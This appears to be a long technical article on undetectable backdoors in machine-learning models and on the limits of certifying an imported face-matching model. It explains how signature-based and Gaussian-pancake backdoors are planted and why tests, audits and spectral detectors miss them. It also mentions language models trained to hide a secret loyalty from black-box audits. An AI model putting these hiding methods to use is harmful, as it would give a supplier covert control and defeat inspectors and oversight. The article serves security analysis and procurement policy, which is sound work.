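# Cryptographically undetectable backdoors and the certification of imported AI models

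## What would a certificate for an imported model have to guarantee?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden mechanism that lets whoever planted it control some of the model's outputs, while the model appears to work normally to everyone else. Researchers have been planting and searching for backdoors since at least 2017, mostly by trial and error. In 2022, four cryptographers defined backdoors precisely and proved that no practical test can detect some of them. For certain simple models, they proved this holds even if the examiner can read every number inside the model.

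Undetectable backdoors are a problem for governments that buy models they cannot train themselves. A state that plans to rely on a foreign company's model for border control or policing has good reason to have an examiner inspect it first and sign a certificate. But it is hard to word a guarantee that the examiner could truthfully sign.

### A model at the border

A model here is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a yes or a no. Most current models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple arithmetic units that pass numbers to the next layer. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. Training sets the weights. A program usually starts with random values, runs the network on a vast number of examples with known answers, and adjusts the weights until the network gives the right answers. According to Quanta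 Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*, an organisation might outsource training because it lacks the expertise or the computing power.

The buyer of an imported model receives essentially a very long list of numbers, the model's weights. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks that the US standards agency NIST publishes, warn that buyers may not be able to check weights for vulnerabilities the way they can often audit open-source software.

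Suppose the adopting state's interior ministry imports a face-matching model to check travellers against a watchlist. The supplier is the foreign developer who trained the model. An inspector examines the model for the adopting state and decides whether to certify it. The model compares each traveller's photograph, which the traveller uploads in advance or a camera takes at the gate, with the faces on the list. If it finds a match, an alarm sounds. Otherwise the traveller passes.

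*Facial Misrecognition Systems* (Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir, 2023) describes how face-matching systems work. The network used in the paper reduces a photograph from 76,800 numbers to a list of 512, chosen so that the lists for two photographs of the same person are close together. The software then measures the distance between the two lists and reports a match if it is below a fixed threshold.

They also showed that a dishonest supplier could stop the network from recognising a chosen person by altering only its last layer. They tested this on ten celebrities, one at a time, and the altered network failed to recognise two photographs of the same celebrity as one person in 97.02 to 98.31 per cent of trials. In most of their experiments, its accuracy on everybody else dropped by less than 0.05 per cent. A second kind of alteration made the network treat two people as the same person, which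 would let one of them cross a border on the other's passport. It worked 98.47 per cent of the time with Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson. No theorem guarantees that these backdoors are undetectable, and Zehavi and colleagues describe both a way to detect the alteration and a variant that evades it.

A backdoor's trigger is the input, or the change to an input, that activates it. In the celebrity experiments, the trigger is the person's own face. Other backdoored face recognisers respond to something the person wears, such as a particular pair of sunglasses or a red hat (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025, *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*). A more flexible design uses a backdoor key, which is secret information that lets its holder produce triggers on demand.

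*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares the two designs using the example of a tax authority that buys a fraud-screening model. The vendor might build in a secret list of people whose filings always get through. Or it might keep a key that makes any fraudulent filing acceptable with a trivial edit, such as writing the street address differently, and sell that service. The second design is worse for the tax authority because the vendor doesn't have to know at delivery whom it wants to protect and can decide years later.

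### How a backdoor differs from an error and from an adversarial example

Even face matchers without a backdoor make mistakes, some of them caused by bad light or an old photograph. The ministry can estimate how many by running the model on pictures the supplier has never seen. That test measures the error rate for ordinary travellers, but it reveals very little about a few inputs built deliberately to trigger a backdoor. A competent attacker makes sure that ordinary travellers almost never produce such an input by accident. The NIST glossary includes this rarity in its definition, because users would become suspicious if the trigger were common in normal operation.

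Adversarial examples are harder to tell apart from backdoors. An adversarial example is an input modified to make the model give a wrong output, and even honestly trained models have many of them. Anyone with enough access to a model can search for its adversarial examples, but finding the inputs that trigger a planted backdoor requires the key.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, the paper behind most of this subject, add further differences. A dishonest trainer can backdoor a model even where the honest training method guarantees that no adversarial examples exist. Proof that the trainer followed the prescribed method may not help either, because the trainer can hide the backdoor in the random numbers that the method consumes. And the change to the input can be much smaller. For an input made of d numbers, naturally occurring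 adversarial examples need a change of roughly the square root of d, against d raised to some small power for the planted ones. With d at 76,800 and the small power set at 0.1, that is about 277 against about 3. (The comparison ignores constant factors and conveys only the scale.)

The distinction matters in practice at a border. Zehavi and colleagues point out that many known physical tricks, such as stickers and printed accessories, look too odd for a controlled checkpoint, and that the attacker often needs to know the reference photographs. A supplier with a key may be able to help its customers avoid both problems, especially with uploaded photographs, where the traveller controls every pixel.

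However, the 2022 definition does not require the key to give its holder more power than everyone else has. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that in one of the 2022 constructions an attacker without the key can efficiently do better than the supplier can with it, which makes the backdoor rather pointless even though it is undetectable. Their own definition therefore measures a backdoor's strength by comparing what the key achieves with the best that any efficient outsider can achieve, and it counts the backdoor as meaningful only if the key achieves more. If outsiders can fool the ministry's model just as easily as the supplier can, that vulnerability is a more urgent problem than the supplier's honesty.

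### The security game

Cryptographers like to state security as a game with fixed rules, so that "nobody can tell" becomes something they can prove or refute. The game of Goldwasser and colleagues has three procedures:

1. Train is the honest training procedure. It draws labelled examples from a source of data and returns a clean model, h.
2. Backdoor draws on the same source and returns a model h̃ together with a backdoor key.
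3. Activate takes an input x and the key and returns a new input x′, within a set distance of x, for which h̃ gives the opposite answer.

In the ministry's case x is a photograph that sets off the alarm, and x′ is a nearly identical photograph that does not.

Opposite the supplier stands a distinguisher, which is any test that tries to tell backdoored models from clean ones. It receives a model from one of the two training procedures and answers 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "clean". Its advantage is the difference between how often it flags backdoored models and how often it flags clean ones:

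advantage = | Pr[A(h̃) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1] |

A test that flags 60 per cent of backdoored models and 10 per cent of clean ones has an advantage of 0.5, the difference between the two rates. A test that flags both at the same rate has no advantage, however many backdoored models it catches. The backdoor is computationally undetectable if every test that runs in feasible time has a negligible advantage. Both terms are defined using a security parameter n, which the designer can raise for more security. A running time is feasible if it grows no faster than some fixed power of n. An advantage is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n² and the inverse of every other fixed power of n.

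The definition fixes the backdooring method first and then considers every feasible test, including tests by people who know everything about the method except the secret key. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove an impossibility result in which the detector is fixed first. If the range of possible training data is unlimited, then for every detector there is some clean data source and some attack against which it does no better than a coin toss. Under that theorem, an inspector who knows what sort of attack to expect might still detect it. The 2022 result rules this out for the backdoors it covers.

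Undetectability in the game is defined relative to Train. It compares the models that Backdoor produces with those that honest training produces, which form the clean reference distribution, so nobody can call a single file of weights undetectably backdoored in isolation. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the strongest 2022 proofs concern networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, which gives the inspector a natural baseline. The ministry may have no such baseline. If the supplier never says how it trained the model, the inspector cannot state precisely what a clean one would look like.

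Undetectability also depends on how much the distinguisher can see. With black-box access it can only send inputs and observe outputs, while white-box access gives it the full description of the model, including all weights. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) also includes the training data in white-box access. A backdoor that is undetectable with white-box access is also undetectable with black-box access, because anyone who holds the weights can run the model, but the reverse is not always true. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker level, at which the distinguisher sees only averages such as the error rate, which is all an agency sees if it certifies models on accuracy figures alone.

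Definitions of undetectability also differ in how much computing power they allow a test. A backdoor is statistically undetectable if no test has more than a small advantage, however much computing power it uses. The best possible test's advantage equals the total variation distance between the clean and the backdoored models. Bogdanov and colleagues achieve statistical undetectability for a class of deep networks, with a distance that tends to zero as the networks grow in the right proportions. Their guarantee is stronger than the 2022 one in that it covers tests with unlimited computing power, but weaker in the advantage it permits. That advantage is small but larger than "negligible" allows, and an efficient test can achieve most of it.

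In a NIST text, Vassilev and colleagues mistakenly describe the 2022 backdoors as "information-theoretically undetectable", another term for statistically undetectable. The 2022 proofs cover only feasible tests, and they rest on hardness assumptions, which are unproved but widely held beliefs that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution. A reader of the NIST text could easily think the result is unconditional.

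Under the last definition, a backdoor is non-replicable if seeing triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones. Formally, an attacker who can request triggered versions of as many inputs as time allows must have at most a negligibly better chance of producing a new triggered input than an attacker who has only the model. Suppose border police seize a doctored photograph along with the original. In one of the 2022 constructions, the trigger adds the key itself to the input, so the police could subtract one photograph from the other to get the key and then trigger the backdoor on any other input. The black-box construction, which borrows from digital signatures, is non-replicable, so the two photographs would not help the police trigger the backdoor on other inputs.

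### Why an efficient certifier cannot be accurate

The ministry wants honest suppliers to usually get a certificate, since otherwise no model will enter service. It also wants to refuse a certificate to any supplier who planted a backdoor.

Suppose an efficient certifier passes clean models with probability p and backdoored models with probability q. The certifier is a distinguisher, since it takes a model and returns one of two answers. If the backdoor is undetectable, no efficient distinguisher has an advantage above some tiny number ε. So p and q differ by at most ε, which means q is at least p − ε.

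If the certifier passes a clean model with probability p = 0.95, it will pass about 950 of every 1,000 clean models and about 950 of every 1,000 undetectably backdoored ones. If the ministry demands that no backdoored model ever pass, then q, the probability of passing a backdoored model, must be 0. In that case p can be at most ε, and the certifier has to turn away almost every honest supplier.

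| Largest advantage of any allowed test (ε) | Backdoored models that pass, if 95% of clean ones do | Clean models that pass, if no backdoored one may |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | at least 94.9999% | at most 0.0001% |
| 0.01 | at least 94% | at most 1% |
| 0.05 | at least 90% | at most 5% |

The certificate costs money but gives the ministry almost no evidence about whether the supplier planted such a backdoor. Suppose the ministry puts the chance that it did at 10 per cent, and the model then passes. If ε is one in a million, the chance is still practically 10 per cent. Even if ε is 0.05, the chance falls only to about 9.5 per cent.

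Pichler and colleagues derive the same result for an attacker who corrupts training data. If clean and backdoored cases are equally likely, a detector's error rate is at least one half minus half the total variation distance between the two kinds of training data. They also observe that almost all published work on defences reports results only on backdoored models, not how often the defence flags clean ones. A detector that flags 95 of 100 backdoored models does no better than chance if it also flags 95 of 100 clean ones.

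Running more tests would not free the ministry from the bound. Ten laboratories using ten different methods and taking a majority vote still amount to one efficient procedure, so the bound applies to them collectively. It also applies to an AI system that inspects the weights, provided the system runs in feasible time. The bound assumes that the inspector has only the model and whatever else the game provides. It does not cover an inspector who has a leaked key, a seized trigger or evidence of how the supplier actually trained the model.

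### What the result does not claim

None of this implies that any particular model has a backdoor. The theorem describes what a supplier could do, so the ministry's 10 per cent figure has to come from other evidence, such as knowledge of the supplier and the government it answers to. Or Zamir, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, told Quanta Magazine that the team did not want people to conclude "Don't use machine learning". Some backdoors can also be detected, because many planters will be careless or will use methods with no proof behind them. Pichler and colleagues accept that detection works in specific scenarios, so the inspector still has reason to run a scan. In their 2024 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues add that some models can be made safe without first determining whether they contain a backdoor.

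The black-box construction works for any classifier, but the white-box proofs of 2022 cover only networks with a single hidden layer. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that those proofs left the general case open.

The defender may have an advantage with some kinds of model. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies a different game, in which the defender tries to recognise the trigger when it arrives and the attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger. Under those rules, an efficient defence exists for decision trees of moderate size, which are flowcharts of simple questions. Given a strong cryptographic assumption, no efficient defence exists for general circuits of moderate size, which can express any efficient computation. The ministry's face matcher is a network with many layers, very different from a decision tree, and the 2022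 proofs do not settle whether it could hide a backdoor from an inspector who has its weights.

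## Can testing the model's answers reveal a backdoor?

Testing a model on fresh examples lets an inspector put an upper limit on its likely failure rate, provided the examples resemble the inputs it will receive in use. If the model fails on a fraction p of such inputs, the chance that it passes N independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ᴺ, which drops below 5 per cent once p exceeds about 3/N. So an inspector who sees no failures in N tests can state with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/N.

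Mansfield and Wayman (2002), in *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices*, call this the Rule of 3. In their example, 300 tests without an error support an error rate of 1 per cent or less. They warn that the rule is too optimistic for biometrics, because real tests are rarely independent. Ten pairs of pictures from each of a hundred people give the inspector less information than one pair from each of a thousand.

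Suppose the ministry runs 30,000 photographs of people on a practice watchlist, each of a different person, and the model catches every one. The ministry can then be fairly confident that the model misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 such people. But suppose the model also has a backdoor that a random photograph activates with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. A trillion random tests would have about a 3 × 10⁻²⁷ chance of finding it. At a trillion tests a second, the ministry would need about 500 million times the age of the universe to have an even chance of finding the backdoor.

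The ministry's estimate is still correct, but it covers only ordinary people on the list, not a traveller who bought a trigger from the supplier.

### A secret checksum

Choosing test inputs carefully works no better than testing at random against even the simplest backdoor in the 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues. That construction adds a secret checksum, a quick arithmetic test on the input, alongside an ordinary network.

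The supplier divides the numbers that make up an input into n groups and picks a random bit, 0 or 1, for each group. An input passes the checksum if every group whose bit is 1 contains an odd number of non-negative values and every group whose bit is 0 contains an even number. The combined network gives the original network's answer unless the input passes, in which case the sign of one chosen number in the input decides the answer.

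An input chosen without knowing the bits has an even chance of passing in each group, so it passes overall with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Anyone who knows the bits can make any input pass by flipping the sign of at most one number per group, plus possibly the number that sets the answer. With n = 128 and a photograph of 76,800 numbers, each group has 600 numbers and the trigger changes at most 129 in total.

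Choosing inputs carefully barely helps the inspector, because a failed test rules out only one of the 2ⁿ possible bit patterns and does not show how close the input came to passing. However the inspector chooses the inputs, the chance of finding one that passes within q tests is at most q/2ⁿ. This bound does not depend on any hardness assumption.

The checksum is weak against anyone who has more than the model's answers. Its bits are inside the network, so a person who reads the network's structure can find the backdoor and use it. Triggered inputs also reveal the bits, because they all share the same pattern of odd and even counts. Goldwasser and colleagues note that a large enough set of them would let an observer learn to trigger the backdoor on other inputs. If a supplier sold triggered inputs, others could soon learn to make and sell their own.

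### How digital signatures work

A digital signature fixes this, because it separates the ability to check a secret mark from the ability to make one. Phones rely on signatures when they install updates: the manufacturer signs the file, and the phone checks the signature before it runs anything. A signature scheme has three procedures:

1. Key generation produces a secret signing key and a matching public verification key.
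2. Signing takes a message and the signing key and returns a signature, which is a string of bits that depends on both.
3. Verification takes a message, a candidate signature and the verification key, and either accepts or rejects.

A signature copied from one message to a different one fails verification. The formal security requirement also covers an attacker who holds the verification key and can request signatures on as many messages as time allows, choosing each message after seeing the earlier results. The scheme is secure if this attacker still has only a negligible chance of producing a valid message-signature pair that the signer did not supply.

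Such schemes can use any one-way function, meaning one that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Multiplying two very large primes is a likely example, since nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product.

An early scheme by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport shows the connection. To prepare to sign a "yes" or "no", the signer picks two secret random numbers, one for each answer, applies the one-way function to both and publishes the results. To sign "yes", the signer reveals the first secret number. Anyone can apply the function to it and compare the result with the published value, but a forger who wanted to sign "no" would have to reverse the function on the second. A longer message needs one pair of secrets per bit, and each set of secrets can safely sign only one message. Later schemes removed that restriction,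 and cryptographers have proved that any one-way function is enough to build a signature scheme that meets the full security requirement.

### The signature backdoor

Goldwasser and colleagues replace the checksum with signature verification, so that the secret no longer has to be in the model at all:

1. The supplier takes any trained classifier h and generates a pair of keys. The signing key is the backdoor key, and the verification key goes into the model.
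2. The backdoored model h̃ reads every input as a message followed by a candidate signature σ. The message consists of w, which is nearly all of the input, and a single bit y.
3. The model runs the verification procedure beside the original classifier.
4. If the signature is invalid, h̃ returns the answer of h. If it is valid, the verifier takes over and h̃ returns whichever answer y encodes.

In symbols, with the two possible answers written as 1 and −1:

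h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)ʸ if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

To trigger the backdoor, the supplier sets y to the answer it wants, signs w and y together, and writes the signature over σ. In a photograph, σ could occupy the lowest-order bits of some pixel values, which in an untouched picture are close to random noise. Setting y and writing a 512-bit signature changes at most 513 bits, so fewer than 1 per cent of the photograph's 76,800 numbers change, each by the smallest possible step. The signature depends on the rest of the photograph, so it varies between photographs, and an inspector can't look for a fixed pattern like the sunglasses or the red hat.

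By the theorem, if one-way functions exist, then for every training procedure there is a backdoor that is both black-box undetectable and non-replicable. The supplier doesn't need the training data, because the construction works on a finished classifier. Anyone who rejects the assumption that one-way functions exist must also give up nearly all of modern cryptography, which depends on it.

The proof shows that an inspector who could find the backdoor by testing could also forge signatures. The models h and h̃ can give different answers only on inputs that contain a valid signature. Suppose some efficient test found such an input with non-negligible probability. A forger with only the verification key could then build h̃, run the test on it and read a valid signature off the input it found. That would break the signature scheme, so if the scheme is secure, no such test exists.

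Until a test finds an input of this kind, every answer it receives is the one the clean model would have given. The test's advantage therefore cannot exceed the chance of forging a signature, which is the ε in the bound on certifiers. For the same reason, h̃ scores as well as h on any test set, unless someone with the key prepared it.

The search fails even if the inspector can read all of h̃, because the forger in the proof has the same information. Reading the model may reveal a backdoor but doesn't help anyone find an input that activates it.

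Non-replicability has a similar proof. Someone who has collected triggered photographs has a set of signed messages, and a new triggered photograph would need a signature that is not in the set. The security requirement already covers this case, since it lets the attacker ask for signatures. The collection might still help in other ways, such as in finding ordinary adversarial examples. To rule that out, the proof considers an attacker who has no triggered photographs. This attacker generates a new pair of keys, puts the new verification key into a copy of the model, and makes as many triggered examples as they like. Any adversarial example they find that contains no valid signature also works on the original model, so the real collection gave no extra help.

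Border police who seize a triggered photograph and keep the exact file can still run it through the model again and see that it raises no alarm. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) studies backdoors that hide passages of text from language models. It similarly finds that simple queries expose the backdoor when the auditor knows the trigger, but audits of the model's outputs fail when the auditor doesn't.

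### What an inspector sees on opening the model

The theorem does not apply to inspectors with white-box access, and Goldwasser and colleagues state that they make no effort to hide the signature scheme from them. Michael Kim, a co-author, told Quanta Magazine that the verifier might be a piece of Python code attached to the network. A face matcher has no obvious need to verify signatures on its pictures, so an inspector who found such code would have good reason to refuse a certificate.

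A more careful supplier could build the verifier from the same units as the rest of the network, putting it in the weights. Neural networks can implement any logical circuit, and for certain signature schemes the verification fits into four layers, so it would not deepen a network that already has at least four. Goldwasser and colleagues expect the result to look more natural than an arbitrary verifier, but they could not prove that it is undetectable. Obfuscation, which scrambles a program without changing what it does, might hide the circuit better, but its known guarantees don't establish white-box undetectability either. Most natural versions of the backdoor also survive further training.

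### A working version for images

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built the signature backdoor for image classifiers and measured how well it works. Their system has two separate blocks, an ordinary network and a signature verifier. A decoder reads a message and a signature from the lowest-order bits of pixels at fixed positions. If the signature is valid, the verifier swaps the network's scores so that a wrong class gets the highest score.

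The tests used ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, and two standard image collections: CIFAR-10, which has tiny pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand. A control test put the message and signature in the wrong place.

| Share of pictures classified correctly | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model, ordinary pictures | 92.26% | 80.11% |
| Backdoored model, signature in the wrong place | 92.29% | 80.11% |
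| Backdoored model, valid signature in the right place | 0.80% | 1.03% |

The control also shows that this version is fragile, because the trigger stops working if it is misplaced by a single pixel. The experiments also assume that the attacker's picture reaches the model in raw form. At the ministry's border, that might be true of an uploaded file, but not of a photograph taken by the camera at the gate.

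The backdoor also slows the model down. Ngo and colleagues tried two signature schemes. Ed25519 has 512-bit signatures, while Dilithium2, which is meant to resist quantum computers, has signatures of about 19,000 bits. Decoding the longer signature from an ImageNet picture took up to 25.8 times as long as running the clean ResNet-18. The relative slowdown was smaller for larger networks, and the researchers suggest that running the decoding in parallel would reduce it. In their published algorithm, the decoder runs on every picture, with or without the trigger. The 2022 theorem covers the model's answers but not its response times, so an inspector who times the model and knows roughly how fast it should run might notice the delay.

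The design also seems to be only partly non-replicable. In the 2022 construction, the supplier signs the rest of the input, but here the signed message is a text of the attacker's choice plus the picture's correct label. Someone who recovered the message and signature from one picture could apparently copy them into another picture of the same class. Ngo and colleagues describe their backdoor as non-replicable because nobody can forge a signature, but this copying would not require forging one.

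The mechanism can also serve as a watermark, which lets a model's owner prove that a copy is stolen. The owner takes 100 pictures of handwritten digits, gives them deliberately wrong labels and signs them. With the valid signatures, the model reproduces all 100 wrong labels. Without them, the CIFAR-10 model reproduces 14 per cent of the wrong labels and the ImageNet model reproduces none. Two further uses are locking out users who have no key and tracing which customer leaked a copy.

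This makes it harder to interpret a verifier found in an imported model. The supplier could claim, perhaps truthfully, that it is a watermark. But this watermark works by letting the holder of a secret key override the model's answer, as a backdoor does. The ministry would do better to insist on a copy without any verifier than to argue about the supplier's intentions.

### What the ministry learns through an interface

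The ministry may not be able to inspect the model's weights, because the supplier may run the model on its own servers or deliver it as compiled software that keeps the weights inaccessible. The ministry can then only test the model through an interface, using methods such as a pilot, a benchmark or a red-team exercise, in which hired experts try to make the model fail.

A pilot at one airport would show how many false alarms the system raises and how long the queues get. It would be a poor way to count missed matches because, as Mansfield and Wayman point out, it is difficult in a live test to establish who was really standing in front of the device. If one of the supplier's customers got through during the pilot with a triggered photograph, the log would record an ordinary traveller who matched nobody on the list. Their guide also treats security and vulnerability testing as separate from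 performance testing, and possibly more important.

Testers running a face-recognition benchmark know who is in each photograph because they have labelled the photographs in advance. In 2018 NIST tested 127 face-recognition algorithms from 45 developers, who submitted prototypes as compiled libraries. The agency ran them as black boxes, so its report does not describe how they work. NIST (2020) kept the same arrangement in a later edition. The benchmark is still running. In August, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a vendor of such systems, announced that it had come first in a search of 12 million identities and in a test of identification at the border from visa photographs. These rankings are useful for comparing accuracy, but by the theorem a developer could add a signature backdoor to its entry and score exactly the same, as long as the verifier did not slow the entry down too much.

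Red teams choose their own inputs and adapt as they go, but this doesn't help against a signature backdoor, because the proof covers every efficient search. It helps more against cruder backdoors. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested a method that feeds a language model's output back to it as the next input. The method flagged five of six models with ordinary backdoors, without knowing the triggers, while repeating the same prompt succeeded in only one of 120 attempts. Other hidden behaviour is harder to find through black-box testing. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) trained language models to secretly serve a particular person or group and, as its title indicates, the audits missed it.

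Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, conclude that query-only methods are unreliable for finding backdoors, because testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and have to guess which ones matter. They add that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers on them without fixing the underlying flaw. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to such audits, arguing that query access should be the minimum for any audit because the answers are direct evidence of how the audited system behaves. The two positions are compatible, and the ministry needs the error rates in any case.

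A rough calculation shows how much a clean red-team report is worth. Suppose the ministry puts the chance of a backdoor at 10 per cent, with 8 per cent for a crude one and 2 per cent for a signature backdoor. Suppose the red team catches five in six crude backdoors, never catches signature backdoors and raises no false alarms. If it finds nothing, the chance of a crude backdoor falls to about 1.4 per cent, while the chance of a signature backdoor rises slightly, to about 2.1 per cent. The test is worth paying for because it cuts the total chance by nearly two thirds. However, the supplier decides which kind to plant, and one that expects a red team has good reason to choose a signature backdoor.

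## Can a backdoor stay hidden from an inspector who holds all the weights?

A backdoor can stay hidden from an inspector who holds all the weights in two simple kinds of network. Goldwasser and colleagues designed a backdoor for each. They also designed the signature backdoor, which adds a verifier that an inspector may find by reading the weights, but these two add nothing to the model. The backdoored network has the same layout and number of weights as a clean one, and no part of it checks for a trigger. The supplier departs from honest training only in how it draws some random numbers, and no feasible test can detect the difference.

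These networks are much simpler than a face matcher. Suppose the ministry also buys a small screening model, which takes a traveller's record as a list of numbers and outputs 1 for "let through" or −1 for "stop and question". The supplier hands over every weight, the training data and the training program.

### Random Fourier features

The first backdoor hides in a type of classifier that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. The simplest classifiers are linear: they multiply each number in the record by a weight, add up the results and take the sign of the total. They train quickly, but many problems are too irregular for them. Rahimi and Recht's method, random Fourier features, first passes the record through a set of random waves and then trains a linear classifier on the results:

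1. For each of m features, the trainer draws a random direction g. This is a list of numbers from a standard Gaussian distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), one for each number in the record. The trainer also draws a random phase b between 0 and 1.
2. The feature's value is cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)). Here ⟨g, x⟩ means multiplying each number in g by the matching number in the record x and adding up the products.
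3. The trainer fits one weight w per feature, using any method for training linear classifiers.

The finished classifier is

h(x) = sgn( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) )

where sgn takes the sign of the total. Training sets only the weights wᵢ. The directions and phases stay as the trainer drew them, so the first layer of an honest network is pure noise, and an inspector expects to see noise there.

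The waves give nearby records similar feature values and distant records unrelated ones. The classifier's output for a new record therefore depends largely on the training examples near it.

### Gaussian pancakes

To plant a backdoor, the supplier needs directions that look like Gaussian noise but share a secret regularity. *Continuous LWE* (Bruna, Regev and colleagues, 2020) defines a problem that provides them. LWE stands for "learning with errors", the problem of solving whole-number linear equations whose right-hand sides are slightly wrong. Much of the cryptography meant to resist quantum computers is based on it. The continuous version, CLWE, replaces the whole numbers with numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution.

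CLWE starts from a secret direction s, a list of n numbers with total length 1. Each sample is a pair (y, z). The first part, y, is a list of n standard Gaussian numbers, and the second is

z = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1)

where "mod 1" means keeping only the part after the decimal point, and e is a small random error of typical size β. The number γ sets how quickly z cycles between 0 and 1 as y moves along the secret direction. If γ is 20 and ⟨y, s⟩ is 0.33, for example, the product is 6.6 and z is about 0.6. The CLWE problem is to tell such pairs from pairs in which z is simply a random number between 0 and 1.

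If we keep only the samples in which z is close to some chosen value, and then discard z, the remaining lists y lie in thin, evenly spaced layers stacked along the secret direction. From other angles they look like an ordinary round Gaussian cloud, which is why cryptographers speak of "Gaussian pancakes". The layers are about 1/γ apart and β/γ thick. With γ at 20 and β at 0.01, they are 0.05 apart and 0.0005 thick, and about 80 of them lie within two standard deviations of the centre.

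Bruna and colleagues keep the samples with z near 0. Goldwasser and colleagues keep those with z near one half, and use the resulting lists as the directions g in the classifier's first layer. The backdoor key, bk, is the secret direction multiplied by γ. Every direction then satisfies

⟨g, bk⟩ ≈ k + ½

for some whole number k, which varies from one direction to the next.

Bruna and colleagues proved that a fast method for solving CLWE would give a fast quantum algorithm for lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (2022) showed that such a method would also give a fast algorithm for the original LWE problem. Researchers have since used Gaussian pancakes for other purposes, including a public-key encryption scheme that *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation* (2024) lists alongside the backdoors.

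### How the key reverses the answer

To trigger the backdoor, the supplier adds the key to the record, number by number. Inside each cosine, this adds k + ½. A cosine repeats after every whole turn, so the k whole turns change nothing, and the remaining half turn reverses the sign:

cos(2π(⟨g, x + bk⟩ + b)) ≈ −cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b))

Every feature changes sign, so the weighted total does too, and the answer flips. This works whatever weights the training produced.

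In a small example, the record is x = (0.5, 0.25), the key is (3, 4), and the network has a single feature with direction g = (0.7, −0.4), phase 0.8 and weight 1. The direction g is a pancake direction for this key, because 0.7 × 3 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.5. Before the trigger, ⟨g, x⟩ is 0.25, the cosine's position is 1.05 turns and the feature is about 0.95, so the model outputs 1. Adding the key changes the record to (3.5, 4.25), the position to 1.55 turns and the feature to about −0.95, so the model outputs −1.

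An honestly drawn direction might be (0.6, −0.4). The same shift then moves the cosine by 0.2 of a turn, and the feature goes from 1 to about 0.31. In a clean network, each feature moves by a different fraction of a turn, so the key has no coordinated effect.

The half turn is only approximate because the pancakes have some thickness. The proof therefore assumes that the classifier's total is never extremely close to zero, where a small error could change the sign. For records near that boundary, the supplier could use standard methods for finding adversarial examples instead.

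The supplier needs to tamper only with the random directions. It can use exactly the data that the ministry specified and run the prescribed program, and the weights wᵢ will be the ones that the program should give for those features. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the backdoor stays undetectable even if the supplier reveals the random numbers it used.

The proof of undetectability starts by supposing that an inspector has a feasible test for telling backdoored models from clean ones. Someone with a batch of directions that could be either plain Gaussian or pancakes could then run the honest training program on them and apply the test to the resulting model. Plain directions would produce a clean model and pancake directions a backdoored one, so the test result would show which kind they had. If nobody can feasibly tell pancakes from plain noise, no such test exists. This applies to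 every feasible test, including any that combines the weights with the training data.

The supplier can also limit how much of the record the trigger changes by planting pancakes in a random selection of positions and filling the rest of each direction with ordinary noise. The theorem describes what happens as records grow, so it allows the number of selected positions to be any fixed power of the record's length. At real sizes, however, a low power can leave few enough combinations to search. For a record of 76,800 numbers, the square root gives 277 positions, but a power of 0.1 gives only 3. A large computer could search the roughly 75 trillion ways to choose 3 positions.

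*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* also points out that, in practice, the altered input must still be meaningful. The key adds fractional and sometimes negative amounts to the input. Pixel values might accommodate these changes after suitable scaling, but a traveller's number of previous visits must be a whole number and cannot be negative.

### Why spectral tests and averages fail

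Many detectors, called spectral tests, look for a direction in which the data vary unusually much or little. They use the eigenvalues, or spectrum, of the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together. They catch many backdoors that come from poisoned training data.

The pancakes hardly change the variance. Along the secret direction, they form narrow, evenly spaced peaks whose heights follow a bell curve. Variance is the average squared distance from the centre, and averaging over these peaks gives almost the same result as averaging over the smooth curve. In the units that Bruna and colleagues use, the difference is of the order of γ²e^(−πγ²), which is about 0.04 when γ is 1 but roughly 10⁻⁵³ when γ is 6.3. With 1,200 directions to measure, chance alone makes an estimate of the variance wrong by about 4 per cent.

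The test works if γ is small. Bruna and colleagues describe a simple algorithm that finds the pancakes by measuring the covariance, in time roughly exponential in γ². The supplier therefore has to pack the layers tightly, and the hardness proof requires γ to be at least 2√n, where n is the number of positions that hold the pancakes. Since the key's length is γ, good concealment requires a long key.

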